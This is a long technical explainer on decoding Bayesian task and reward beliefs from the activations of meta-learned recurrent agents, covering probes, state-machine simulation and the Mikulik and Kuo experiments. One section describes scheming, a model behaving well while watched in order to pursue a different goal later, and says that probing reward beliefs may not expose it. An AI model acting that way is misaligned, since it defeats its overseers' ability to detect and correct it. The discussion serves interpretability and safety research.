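# Reading inferred task beliefs from the activations of meta-learned agents

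## Task beliefs, and how they are read from a network

Meta-learning means training a machine-learning system on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one of the same kind quickly. In the memory-based version, the system is a neural network whose internal state carries over from one step to the next. The network adapts to a new task only through changes in that state, while its weights stay fixed after training. When such a network learns by reinforcement, from a numerical reward for its actions, it must infer in every episode which of the possible tasks it faces and what that task rewards. Its answer at any step must be in its activations, the numbers its units pass along as it runs, because nothing else in the network changes. Researchers have tried to read the answer from the activations of networks small enough that they could calculate the right answer and, more recently, from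 those of large language models, where they can only estimate it.

A task belief here is the set of probabilities, encoded in an agent's internal state, for each possible task given what the agent has seen so far. A reward belief is the part of the task belief that concerns what earns reward. Calling these probabilities "beliefs" does not imply that the agent has experiences or convictions.

The usual setup dates from November 2016, when two groups published versions of it. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, used bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown payout rates. At the start of each episode their program drew a payout probability for each of two arms, uniformly between 0 and 1, hid both from the network and reset the network's internal state. The network then had 100 pulls, and at every step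 it received its previous action, the reward from that action and the step number. After 20,000 training episodes the researchers froze the weights and ran 300 new episodes. The frozen network still adapted within each one. It lost less reward to bad pulls than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed bandit algorithms, and more than the Gittins index, the optimal method for this problem. (These results average the best five of 100 hyperparameter settings, so they show what the method can do more than what it usually does.)

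Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, covered a broader range of environments, up to mazes that the agent sees as images, and let the memory persist over several attempts at one environment before wiping it for the next environment. They also explained that the agent has to act on its belief about which environment it is in, as long as different environments call for different strategies. If one strategy is best everywhere, training gives the agent no reason to tell the tasks apart. A review, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes the arrangement as slow learning in the weights combined with fast, implicit adaptation in the hidden state.

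### From the training objective to Bayes' rule

Why expect the internal state to hold anything as orderly as probabilities? The main theoretical argument comes from Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. It is easiest to follow for a network that only predicts. Let $\theta$ stand for the hidden task, $P(\theta)$ for how often the designers draw it, and $\tau$ for a whole sequence of observations $x_1, x_2, \dots$ The network assigns the sequence a probability $\pi(\tau)$ and pays a loss of $-\log \pi(\tau)$, which is large when it gave a low probability to what happened. Its average loss over training is

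$$\mathbf{E}[\ell] = -\sum_{\theta} P(\theta) \sum_{\tau} P(\tau|\theta)\,\log \pi(\tau).$$

The loss term depends on the sequence and never on $\theta$, so the sum over tasks collapses into $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log\pi(\tau)$, where $P(\tau)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)P(\tau|\theta)$ is the mixture of all the tasks. That quantity is smallest when $\pi$ equals $P$. The best possible predictor is therefore the mixture itself, and conditioning the mixture on $h$, the observations so far, gives

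$$\pi^*(x_t \mid h) = \sum_{\theta} P(x_t \mid \theta, h)\,P(\theta \mid h).$$

The factor $P(\theta \mid h)$ is the posterior, the probability of each task given the evidence up to that step. Nobody programs the network to compute it, but the training loss is lowest when the network behaves like a system that averages the predictions for all tasks, weighting each by its posterior probability.

For an agent that acts, the loss becomes negative reward. The designers do not know the optimal policy in advance, so training has to improve the policy and average over tasks at the same time. If it converges, the result is a Bayes-optimal agent, one that updates by Bayes' rule from the true task distribution and acts to maximise expected return. For a single choice, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, write the value that such an agent gives to an action $a$ as

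$$Q(a)=\sum_\theta p(\theta)\sum_o p_\theta(o|a)\,r(o),$$

the expected reward $r$ over the possible outcomes $o$, averaged over tasks by their current probability. Only the average counts, which makes the agent indifferent to risk.

A task belief alone does not determine an agent's behaviour. Ortega and colleagues also give a recipe for meta-learning a Thompson sampler, an agent that chooses each action with the probability that an expert would take it. It relies on the same kind of posterior as the Bayes-optimal agent but explores differently. Researchers who read a belief from a network therefore still have to find out how the network uses it to choose actions.

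The argument requires that the true task be among those that training covers. The network must be able to express the optimal solution, have enough memory for it, and start every episode from the same internal state. Most importantly, training must reach the minimum, which Ortega and colleagues themselves call "a very strong assumption". Duan and colleagues found that this assumption can fail on larger problems. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, their agent collected 6.7 units of reward on average, against 6.6 for the Gittins index; with 50 arms and 500 pulls, it collected 438.9 against 463.7. When they trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins choices, it matched them, so the network could express the better solution but reinforcement learning had failed to find it. Bayes-optimality also depends on how the environment generates the training experience. Grau-Moya and colleagues altered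 this process, for instance by adding a second agent that anticipates the learner's plans and helps them succeed, and obtained risk-seeking agents that are not Bayes-optimal.

The argument also supports no definite conclusion about inputs unlike those in training, including sequences longer than the training episodes. Within its assumptions, it is a mathematical result about an optimum. Experiments are needed to show whether trained networks come close to that optimum. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using tasks with known optimal solutions.

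Ortega and colleagues show that meta-learning can also arise without a designer who specifies a family of tasks, when a single source generates all the data and the learner's memory is finite. Over a long enough stream, some memory state must recur repeatedly. The stretches between its recurrences then act as episodes, and the condition of the source at the start of each stretch acts as the hidden task. They note that designers cannot easily control what the system meta-learns in this case, which they mention as an open problem for AI safety.

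### What the memory has to keep

A sufficient statistic is a summary of the history that keeps everything relevant to prediction or action. In Mikulik and colleagues' bandit example, an optimal player needs only the number of successes and failures for each arm if the arms pay out independently. Ortega and colleagues use a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the outset, the probability of heads on the next toss is $(n_H+1)/(n+2)$ after $n_H$ heads in $n$ tosses. Heads then tails gives the same prediction as tails then heads, so the summary can omit the order of the tosses.

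A sufficient statistic is minimal if it keeps nothing beyond what sufficiency requires. A complete record of a series of coin tosses is sufficient but far from minimal. Ordinary training does not favour minimality, and Ortega and colleagues observe that trained networks often lack it. A network's state may therefore contain the correct belief along with much that a Bayesian reasoner would have discarded, or it may contain only information from which the belief could be worked out.

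The belief state generalises the posterior to cases where the hidden thing changes as the agent acts. It is the posterior distribution over the hidden state of the environment, given the history. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, write its update, after action $a$ and observation $o$, as

$$b'(s') = \eta\, O(o|s',a) \sum_{s} T(s'|s,a)\,b(s).$$

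Here $b(s)$ is the old probability of hidden state $s$, $T$ is the probability that $s$ changes to $s'$, $O$ is the probability of seeing $o$ in the new state, and $\eta$ rescales the results so they sum to 1. If the hidden state is a task that stays the same for the whole episode, $T$ has no effect and the formula reduces to Bayes' rule over tasks.

### Two reward rules

Suppose an agent has two levers, and one of two reward rules applies. The left lever gives a reward on 90% of pulls under rule A and 30% under rule B. The right lever gives a reward on 60% of pulls under either rule. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 in each rule.

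The left lever pays. To update, multiply each rule's probability by the likelihood of what happened, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for B, and divide by their sum. Rule A now stands at 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. A longer run of pulls looks like this:

| Observation | Likelihood under A | Likelihood under B | Belief in A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 0.50 |
| Left lever pays | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
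| Left lever pays again | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Right lever pays | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| Left lever fails to pay | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The belief changes according to the ratio of the two likelihoods. Each payout on the left multiplies the odds on A by three, so they go from 1:1 to 3:1 to 9:1. A failure on the left divides them by seven. A payout on the right multiplies them by one, so the agent learns nothing about the rule however often it pulls right. Any observation that is equally likely under two reward rules also leaves their odds unchanged. This limits every attempt to find a reward belief in a network, because if nothing the agent has seen distinguishes two rules, a correct belief about them is the prior.

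The example also shows why a belief is useful. When the belief in A is 0.5, the left lever has an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as the right lever. With one pull left, the agent has no reason to prefer either. With two pulls left, it should start on the left. If that pull is rewarded, which has probability 0.6, the belief rises to 0.75 and a second left pull has an expected reward of 0.75. If it isn't, the belief drops to 0.125 and the agent can switch to the right lever, with an expected reward of 0.6. This plan earns 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.29 on average, compared with 1.20 for starting on the right and learning nothing. An optimal agent for this task needs to track only the current belief in A and the number of pulls remaining.

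### Decoding a belief, comparing its geometry, changing it

The simplest way to look for such a belief is with a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general method, in which an experimenter runs a trained network on many inputs, records its activations, and trains a separate model to predict a chosen property from them. A linear probe, the most restricted kind, can only take a weighted sum of the activations. For the two levers, the experimenter would calculate the correct belief at every step of many episodes, fit the weights on some episodes, and check the predictions on the rest. If the predictions are accurate, the belief is decodable, meaning that a linear map can extract it from the activations.

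Decoding a belief from a network's activations does not show that the network computes that belief. In the example, each left payout adds about 1.10 to the log-odds of rule A and each left failure subtracts about 1.95, so the log-odds are a weighted sum of two counts. A linear probe would recover the log-odds perfectly from a network that stores the two counts separately and never combines them into a belief. A more flexible probe could do the whole inference from a raw record of the pulls.

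A probe can also succeed by reading something that is merely correlated with its target. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for the grammatical category of words that may succeed because the network encodes which word it is. A probe for task belief could similarly succeed by reading how much reward the agent has collected. Belinkov reviews the usual checks. One is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. Another, from Hewitt and Liang, is to give the probe a control task with random labels, which it can solve only by memorising. Linear probes tend to do well on the real task and badly on the control, which is the desired result, while more complex probes often do well on both. The comparison with an untrained network matters in this field because, in bandit tasks, Mikulik and colleagues often found no significant difference between trained and untrained networks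 in how closely their states could be mapped to those of the optimal agent. This is probably because a large random recurrent network gives each history its own state and so memorises everything.

A geometric comparison examines how the states lie relative to one another. One version, representational similarity analysis, takes many pairs of moments and checks whether moments with similar correct beliefs also have similar activations. Because it trains no probe, it avoids some of the doubts about what a probe has learned. It can also detect differences that a probe misses. For example, a left payout followed by a left failure leaves the belief in A at 0.3, and so does the reverse order. The two histories produce the same activations in a network that encodes only the belief, but different activations in one that also encodes the order, even though a linear probe might still report 0.3 for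 both. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network of 20 memory cells to predict coin tosses and plotted its states along their two main directions. The states formed a lattice very similar to the one that the counts of heads and tails would form. Kuo and colleagues also test whether the states of two agents correspond in their transitions and outputs, because they argue that decoding measures only correlation.

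A good match in geometry shows what the activations contain, but the network may not use that information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as well established that probing measures whether information is available in a representation, not whether it has any causal role. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) illustrates this with a toy case. A model must report a label $Z$, either 0 or 1, and its internal state contains $Z$ exactly. It gives the answer "zero" a score of 0 and the answer "one" a score of $Z-2$, which is either −2 or −1. The model therefore always answers "zero", even though $Z$ can be decoded perfectly from its internal state and even from the scores.

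Experiments on real networks have given mixed results. Belinkov reports that Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for the grammatical number of a subject to adjust a language model's activations, and the model became better at making verbs agree with their subjects. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's representations, and found that removing an easily decoded property sometimes did little harm to the model's performance. High decoding accuracy therefore does not predict whether a network depends on the decoded property.

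To test whether a representation influences behaviour, the experimenter has to change the activations and observe what the agent does. Patching replaces part of the state with the corresponding part from another episode, while steering adds a vector to the state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to steer, which is to average the activations over cases with a property, subtract the average over cases without it, and add a multiple of the difference while the network runs. A linear probe's weights can also serve as the steering direction. If steering in that direction consistently changes the target behaviour, that is evidence that the representation causally influences it.

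The test can be quite precise when the correct belief is known. On its last pull, an agent in the lever example should choose left if its belief in A is above 0.5 and right if it is below. A push that lowers the decoded belief from 0.75 to 0.6 should not change the choice, but one that lowers it to 0.4 should reverse it. An agent that switches levers after any disturbance of the same size would fail the test.

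Interventions can also mislead. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering direction found on one task or model may not carry over to another, and that steering can affect several features at once or change behaviour through a pathway the network does not normally use. A null result is also ambiguous, because large transformers, the networks behind current language models, can hold the same information in many components. Changing one copy may therefore do nothing even if the network relies on the information. The most convincing evidence for a task belief would combine a known correct value, an accurate reading that an untrained network cannot match, and a change in behaviour of the size and direction expected from the altered belief.

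### When the agent cannot see the reward

The classic agents have the advantage of receiving the reward as an input. When Wang and colleagues removed that input and left the others in place, performance fell to chance on all their bandit tasks. Ortega and colleagues likewise say in a footnote that designers must pass the reward to the agent separately if it does not follow from the agent's actions and observations.

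A language model in reinforcement learning usually gets no such input. It reads a prompt, writes an answer or works through a task with software tools, and a grader scores the result after the episode. The score goes to the algorithm that updates the weights. During the episode, the model has only indirect evidence about the grading, such as a prompt that mentions a test suite or an error message from a tool. A reward belief has to come from that evidence and any expectations that earlier training left in the weights.

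For the levers, anyone can compute that the belief should be 0.75 after one payout and check the network against that value. A phrase in a prompt might be three times as common in tasks graded by one rule as in tasks graded by another, and it should then have the same effect as the payout, but normally nobody knows that ratio. The experimenter therefore has no correct posterior to compare the probe with and needs a substitute, such as a model deliberately taught what its graders reward. Uninformative evidence is also likely to be common. The same prompt and tool output could appear whether the grader checks that the tests pass or that the program does what the user wanted, and then nothing within the episode shows which grader is in use.

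That ambiguity matters most for a model that behaves well because of the grading. Scheming is behaving well in training or under observation in order to pursue a different goal later. A scheming model can therefore look exactly like one with no such plan for as long as developers are watching. Barez and colleagues note that standard behavioural safeguards are not robust to such failures, which they call deceptive alignment, and this is a reason to look at the activations instead. But it is far from obvious that reading a model's belief about what is rewarded, while it works, would let developers detect that its good behaviour depends on that belief, because a model with no hidden goal may hold the same belief about its grader.

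## Recurrent agents compared with Bayes-optimal agents

The argument that training leads to Bayesian behaviour applies to an ideal end point. Mikulik and colleagues at DeepMind measured how close real networks come to it. They chose tasks simple enough that they could compute the exact Bayesian solution, trained ordinary recurrent networks on them, and compared the networks' behaviour and step-to-step changes in internal state with those of the Bayes-optimal agents.

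### Fourteen tasks with exact solutions

Ten of the tasks involve only prediction. At the start of each episode the program draws a hidden parameter, such as the bias of a coin. For 20 steps the network gives probabilities for the next observation, sees it, and incurs a loss. Three tasks use coins, with a prior over the bias that is uniform, favours extreme biases, or favours coins that mostly land tails. Three use a three-sided die, two use normally distributed numbers with an unknown mean, and two use waiting times with an unknown rate. In each case a few running numbers summarise the evidence exactly. For a coin they are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which start at values set by the prior; $\alpha$ goes up by one with each head and $\beta$ with each tail. The optimal probability of heads is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$.

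The other four tasks are two-armed bandits, two with rewards of 1 or 0 and two with normally distributed rewards. In one of the bandits with rewards of 1 or 0, both arms are equally promising at first. In the other, the first arm gives a reward of 1 on two thirds of pulls on average, and the second on one third. The optimal player keeps two running numbers for each arm and uses them to look up the best choice in a precomputed table of Gittins indices.

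Each network had an input layer, an LSTM (a recurrent layer with gates that control what it stores) and an output layer. The layers were 32 units wide for prediction and 256 for bandits. An LSTM carries two vectors of this width from step to step, so its memory held 64 or 512 numbers, compared with two to four in the Bayesian agent. The researchers trained ten networks per task, for 10 million steps in the prediction tasks and 100 million in the bandits. An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of Mikulik and colleagues' paper called the amount of training for such simple functions "eye-watering".

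For predictions, the measure of behavioural difference over $K$ test episodes is

$$d = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{20} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_t^{\mathrm{Opt}} \,\|\, \pi_t^{\mathrm{RNN}}\right),$$

where $\pi_t^{\mathrm{Opt}}$ and $\pi_t^{\mathrm{RNN}}$ are the two agents' predictions at step $t$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the extra log loss that the network should expect to pay for not predicting optimally. For the coin with a uniform prior, $d$ was 3.178 before training and 0.006 after it, summed over all 20 tosses. In the bandits several policies can be equally good, so the researchers compared rewards instead of action probabilities. The gap in the bandit with equal arms shrank from 0.109 to 0.005. (The formula in the paper adds up the rewards of an episode, but these values look like averages per pull, since an optimal player is already about 0.2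 ahead of a random one after three pulls.)

The networks also performed about as well as the optimal agents for 30 steps, although they had trained on only 20. The ten training runs on each task behaved differently early on and then converged on the Bayes-optimal behaviour, as the theory predicts. Agents without a recurrent memory, which saw only the last few steps, did far worse.

Good behaviour alone is not enough to identify an agent's internal computation, because the agent could make the same choices from a set of counts or from a complete record of the episode.

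### How state-machine simulation works

To compare the internals, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed a method from theoretical computer science. Both agents are state machines. Each has a state $s$, a rule $g$ that turns the state and a new input $x$ into the next state, and a rule $f$ that turns them into an output. Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if some function $\phi$ translates the states of $N$ into states of $M$ so that, for every state that $N$ can reach and every input,

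$$\phi\big(g_N(x,s)\big) = g_M\big(x,\phi(s)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad f_N(x,s) = f_M\big(x,\phi(s)\big).$$

The left-hand condition requires the translation to remain correct after every update, and the right-hand condition requires the two machines to produce the same output. If each machine can simulate the other, they are computationally equivalent.

In the bandit with equal arms, every count starts at 1. Suppose the left arm pays, then fails, then the right arm pays, then the left arm pays again. The Bayesian state is now (3, 2) for the left arm and (2, 1) for the right, with estimated payout rates of 3/5 and 2/3. The network's state after the same four pulls is a list of 512 numbers, which $\phi$ has to turn into (3, 2, 2, 1). If the right arm then pays once more, $\phi$ has to turn the network's new state into (3, 2, 3, 1), the new Bayesian state. The Bayes-optimal player, given the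 translated state, must also make the same choice as the network. If these conditions hold for every history, we can interpret the network's activity as updating four counts.

No trained network will meet these conditions exactly, and nobody can check every possible history. The researchers therefore used an approximate version:

1. They gave both agents identical inputs. In the prediction tasks this only required the same random seed. In the bandits, the trained network played, and the Bayes-optimal agent received the network's record of actions and rewards, including the results of pulls it might not have made itself.
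2. They reduced the network's state to its first few principal components, the directions along which the states vary most, keeping as many components as the Bayesian state has numbers. They rescaled these components to equal variance and treated the Bayesian state in the same way.
3. They trained a separate small network with three hidden layers to act as $\phi$, predicting one agent's reduced state from the other's. It learned from 500 episodes.
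4. On 500 new episodes they computed the state dissimilarity $D_s$, the mean squared error between the translated state and the state that the target agent was really in.
5. They placed the translated state in the target agent, let that agent produce an output, and compared it with the output of the original agent. The difference is the output dissimilarity $D_o$.

They then repeated the procedure with the agents' roles swapped. Because of the rescaling, a $\phi$ that ignored its input and always returned the average state would have a $D_s$ of about 1, so a $D_s$ of 0.03 means the translation captures roughly 97% of the variation.

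Translating from the network to the Bayesian agent is a kind of decoding, since $\phi$ estimates the belief from activations. Translating from the Bayesian agent to the network is closer to an intervention. The researchers construct a memory from a correct belief, overwrite the network's own memory with it, and see whether the network still gives the right output. Because $\phi$ supplies only the first two to four of the memory's 64 or 512 components, they set the rest to their average values.

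### Beliefs in the networks that predict

The values below are medians over the ten training runs, with the untrained network's value before the slash and the trained network's after it. The labels give the prior from which the program drew the hidden parameter.

| Prediction task | Behaviour, $d$ | $D_s$, network to Bayesian | $D_o$, Bayesian to network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, Beta(1, 1) | 3.178 / 0.006 | 0.343 / 0.031 | 0.152 / 0.030 |
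| Coin, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 5.069 / 0.007 | 0.350 / 0.025 | 0.242 / 0.088 |
| Coin, Beta(1, 5) | 6.079 / 0.001 | 0.445 / 0.023 | 0.289 / 0.156 |
| Die, Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) | 3.755 / 0.005 | 0.091 / 0.014 | 0.176 / 0.010 |
| Die, Dirichlet(0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 6.865 / 0.007 | 0.052 / 0.012 | 0.325 / 0.024 |
| Die, Dirichlet(1, 1, 0.1) | 9.204 / 0.006 | 0.050 / 0.010 | 0.438 / 0.024 |
| Unknown mean, Normal(0, 1) | 9.849 / 0.014 | 0.356 / 0.116 | 0.461 / 0.111 |
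| Unknown mean, Normal(1, 1) | 25.304 / 0.030 | 0.214 / 0.011 | 1.277 / 0.746 |
| Waiting time, Gamma(1, 0.5) | 155.484 / 0.066 | 0.415 / 0.193 | 10.804 / 0.412 |
| Waiting time, Gamma(5, 1) | 240.721 / 0.005 | 0.185 / 0.028 | 12.984 / 0.601 |

In every prediction task, training made the Bayesian state easier to recover from the network, reducing the error by a factor of between 2 and 19. This partly answers another reviewer, who could not tell whether the match came from the agent or from the three-layer network used as $\phi$. The comparison used a $\phi$ of the same size for the untrained networks, so its flexibility alone cannot explain the improvement.

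The die tasks give the best evidence that predictions depend on the part of the state that resembles a belief. With the uniform prior, the trained network's predictions differ from the optimal ones by 0.005. When the researchers replace the network's memory with a state built from the Bayesian counts and average values everywhere else, the difference is only 0.010. The network evidently needs little beyond the counts to predict well.

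The same operation greatly increases the difference on other tasks. The difference rises from 0.001 to 0.156 for the coin that tends to land tails, and from 0.030 to 0.746 for the second task with an unknown mean.

### Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads

When Mikulik and colleagues translated network states into Bayesian ones, the outputs agreed closely in nearly all tasks. They conclude that the Bayes-optimal agents simulate the trained networks very well, but that the networks do not always simulate the Bayes-optimal agents. They suspect that the networks learned sufficient statistics that are not minimal, meaning that these statistics keep distinctions that Bayes' rule discards.

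Their example is a coin that lands heads, tails, heads in one episode and tails, heads, heads in another. Starting from a uniform prior, the Bayesian state after either episode is (3, 2), which gives a probability of 0.6 for heads on the next toss. A trained network may end the two episodes in different states. $\phi$ can still translate from the network to the Bayesian state by mapping both network states to (3, 2). In the opposite direction, $\phi$ would have to map (3, 2) to two different network states. It minimises its squared error by returning their average, but the network may never enter that state, so training may never have shaped the prediction it makes there.

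A network could retain a lot of this surplus detail. After 20 tosses there are 21 possible head counts but more than a million possible sequences. In the 1-or-0 bandits, 20 pulls allow 1,771 different sets of counts and about 1.1 trillion histories. Strong regularisation, a penalty that limits a network's effective capacity, might lead a network to merge equivalent histories, but the researchers warn that too much can leave it unable to represent all the states it needs.

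Mikulik and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but the results don't establish it. In the second unknown-mean task, where the overwritten memory did the most damage relative to its state error, $D_s$ from the Bayesian agent to the network was only 0.006. So $\phi$ set the main components to almost exactly the right values, and the prediction was still wrong. The problem may lie in the components that the researchers set to their averages. These account for only 6% of the variance in that task, but a direction with little variance can still have a strong effect on the output. The same failure would occur whether these components record the order of the observations, as the researchers suppose, or hold some of the belief itself.

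The share of variance explained by the first components is also a poor sign of learning. It ranged from 88% to 97% in the trained networks and from 93% to 98% in the untrained ones, and in ten of the fourteen tasks it was higher before training.

Another reviewer thought that the paper played down the failed translation. The extra distinctions could be accidental patterns learned from the training data, which might alter behaviour on unfamiliar tasks even though they are harmless on familiar ones. The experiments tested longer episodes, but not tasks drawn from a different distribution. Even a probe that recovered the Bayesian state perfectly would not show someone monitoring the agent's beliefs what else in its memory could affect later actions.

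### What an untrained network already contains

The bandit results are weaker evidence than the prediction results, even though the trained networks play almost optimally. The table again gives values before and after training.

| Bandit task | Reward gap | $D_s$, network to Bayesian | $D_o$, network to Bayesian | $D_o$, Bayesian to network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal arms, pays 1 or 0 | 0.109 / 0.005 | 0.036 / 0.023 | 0.114 / 0.002 | 0.045 / 0.104 |
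| Unequal arms, pays 1 or 0 | 0.151 / 0.004 | 0.028 / 0.040 | 0.150 / 0.004 | 0.005 / 0.008 |
| Normal payouts, prior Normal(0, 1) | 0.415 / 0.010 | 0.061 / 0.038 | 0.419 / 0.011 | 0.438 / 0.430 |
| Normal payouts, prior Normal(0, 0.1) | 0.083 / 0.002 | 0.119 / 0.099 | 0.085 / 0.003 | 0.060 / 0.068 |

With equal arms, $\phi$ recovers the Bayesian state with an error of 0.023 from a trained network and 0.036 from an untrained network with random weights. With unequal arms, the error is lower for the untrained network.

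Mikulik and colleagues hypothesize that the untrained networks' low errors come from a reservoir effect, a term from research on large random recurrent networks, but they did not test this separately. Each combination of action and reward pushes the state of such a network in its own direction, and later inputs transform the result, so different histories generally end in different states. The untrained network's state is therefore a record of the whole episode. The counts are a simple function of that record, and a $\phi$ with three layers of 256 units can learn to compute them. In that case, $\phi$ performs the inference and the agent only stores the history.

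Output dissimilarity in the direction from network to Bayesian agent mostly measures how well the network plays, which the researchers had already established from its behaviour. With equal arms, it falls from 0.114 to 0.002 over training. But the measure compares the Bayes-optimal player's rewards with the network's own, and its values are almost the same as the reward gaps in the second column, in all four tasks and both before and after training. They match because $\phi$ recovers good counts from the network at both stages, and the Bayes-optimal player makes good choices from good counts.

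Translating Bayesian states into network memory could have provided independent evidence, but in this direction the trained networks do no better than the untrained ones. With equal arms, a trained network whose memory is overwritten with a translated Bayesian state falls 0.104 short of the optimal reward, about as far as an untrained network. Some values in this column are hard to interpret. With unequal arms, an untrained network falls 0.151 short of the optimal reward when it acts from its own state but comes within 0.005 when it acts from a translated one, and the paper does not explain why.

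The agents that act played near-optimally, and the counts can be recovered from their memory, but the experiment does not show that training created an internal belief or that the agents use one to choose their actions. Kuo and colleagues revisited the bandit result in 2025 with the same method and a different form of training.

The choice of test episodes may partly explain the untrained networks' good scores. The trained network generated all the bandit histories, including those fed to the untrained networks. A competent player soon settles on one arm, which leaves fewer kinds of history to tell apart. A reviewer asked how this affected the validity of the results and whether using histories from the optimal agent would have changed them.

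*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) reports the mutual information between a recurrent agent's hidden state and the correct belief, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. It rose during training, even on histories generated by partly or completely random actions. If the networks had kept a perfect record of each history before training, their hidden states would already have contained all the information about the belief. The increase therefore suggests that the untrained networks in those environments kept an incomplete record, or at least one from which the belief was harder to extract.

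### What a probe has to beat

A probe can explain most of the variation in the correct belief even if the agent has learned nothing. In the bandit with equal arms, $\phi$ explains roughly 96% of the variation on a network with random weights, and training raises this to about 98%. Only the improvement can count as evidence of something the agent learned.

The minimum comparison is a probe of the same size, fitted from scratch to an untrained network with the same architecture and inputs. It is also useful to give the probe the raw history of actions and rewards instead of the agent's activations. If it recovers the belief equally well, the activations have contributed nothing beyond the data. Testing on histories from a different policy also helps, because the probe then cannot rely on patterns specific to one policy.

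These comparisons are still needed when the probe is linear. Counts are sums over past events, so a linear probe could also recover them from a random network that adds up its inputs even approximately.

A trained agent may have a belief even when decoding works no better on it than on an untrained network. If nearly all the information can be decoded from both networks, decoding cannot distinguish between them, and better evidence then has to come from the geometry of the states or from interventions. Mikulik and colleagues' overwriting test is an early intervention, but it replaces the entire memory at once. A more precise test would change only the belief about one arm.

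### From small tasks to larger ones

Mikulik and colleagues compared agents only on tasks with tractable solutions, but they expect the findings to hold qualitatively for a large range of meta-learned systems. They also suggest that meta-learning might approximate Bayes-optimal agents for tasks where nobody yet has a tractable model. They note that in more complex cases the network may be unable to express the optimal policy, or training may not converge to it, and they call for further study of the resulting suboptimal solutions. The simulation method does not need a Bayes-optimal agent, so researchers could use it to compare any two agents. The main obstacle they foresee is generating test histories that cover enough of what a complex agent might experience.

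The reviewer who complained about the amount of training also pointed out that the best action in a two-armed bandit is a smooth, simple function of the counts. Chess and Go have no such simple rule for choosing a move, and programs for those games search ahead, which these recurrent agents cannot do. In such games, even a perfect reading of an agent's belief would explain much less of its behaviour. The area chair accepted Mikulik and colleagues' submission but remained sceptical, because analytically solvable tasks seemed fundamentally different from problems of real significance.

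The Bayes-optimal agent is also the right standard only for agents trained in the usual way. Grau-Moya and colleagues later trained agents that received the outputs of an ensemble of other learners, whose disagreement signals an unfamiliar situation. These agents respond to that disagreement in ways that a Bayes-optimal agent would not. If one of them failed the simulation test, the reason could be that it handles uncertainty differently, so the failure would not show that it had no task belief.

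## Recurrent agents trained also to predict what comes next

The bandit-playing agents that Mikulik and colleagues studied chose well, but they did not reliably work when a translated Bayesian state replaced their memory. Training had rewarded them only for their choices. Kuo and colleagues tested whether also training an agent to predict its next observation and reward brings its internal state closer to the Bayesian belief. The idea comes partly from predictive coding, the neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input.

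### A bottleneck that has to predict

Their agent starts with a recurrent encoder of 256 units, which receives the current observation, the previous action and the reward at every step. The encoder feeds a bottleneck, a narrow layer of 4 to 16 numbers depending on the task. Half of these numbers are the means of a hidden variable $m_t$ and half are its variances, so the layer describes a probability distribution. Two small decoder networks take a sample of $m_t$ and the action $a_t$ that the agent chooses, and predict the next observation $o_{t+1}$ and the next reward $r_{t+1}$. At each step, training maximises

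$$\mathbf{E}\big[\log p(o_{t+1}|m_t,a_t)+\log p(r_{t+1}|m_t,a_t)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(m_t|\tau_{:t})\,\|\,q(m_{t-1}|\tau_{:t-1})\big],$$

where $q$ is the distribution in the bottleneck, $\tau_{:t}$ is the history so far and $\beta$ is 0.01. The first two terms are high when the predictions are accurate. The last term penalises any change in the distribution since the previous step, so a change is worthwhile only if it improves the predictions enough. This arrangement imitates a Bayesian update.

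A separate policy network reads the bottleneck and chooses the action. It learns from reward, but its gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights, stop at the bottleneck, so the encoder learns only from prediction. For comparison, Kuo and colleagues trained a standard recurrent agent on reward alone, with the same layer sizes, including the bottleneck, but no decoders. The decoders add 30–40% to the training time.

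### Results on the six task families

The first family is the two-armed bandit, with 40 pulls. In the second, each arm switches between a high and a low reward rate with a probability of 0.1 per step. In the Tiger task, an agent chooses between two doors, one hiding a treasure with a reward of 10 and the other a tiger with a penalty of 100. It can listen for the tiger at a penalty of 1, but what it hears is right only 70% or 80% of the time, depending on the version. In the dynamic Tiger task, the tiger may also change doors. The last two families are the oracle bandit and the latent goal cart.

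Like Mikulik and colleagues, Kuo and colleagues used state-machine simulation to compare the agents with Bayes-optimal ones, but they used histories that the Bayes-optimal agent generated. On these histories too, untrained recurrent layers mapped to the Bayesian state with a low error. The table gives the errors for the trained agents' bottlenecks, in hundredths, with the standard agent before the slash and the predictive agent after it.

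| Task | Near-optimal return | Error, agent to Bayesian state | Error, Bayesian to agent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | both | 5.41 / 1.77 | 5.38 / 0.81 |
| Changing bandit, symmetric arms | both | 0.19 / 0.21 | 2.38 / 1.09 |
| Tiger, 80% accuracy | both | 0.08 / 0.31 | 8.04 / 2.92 |
| Dynamic Tiger, 80% accuracy | both | 0.04 / 0.10 | 6.27 / 1.78 |
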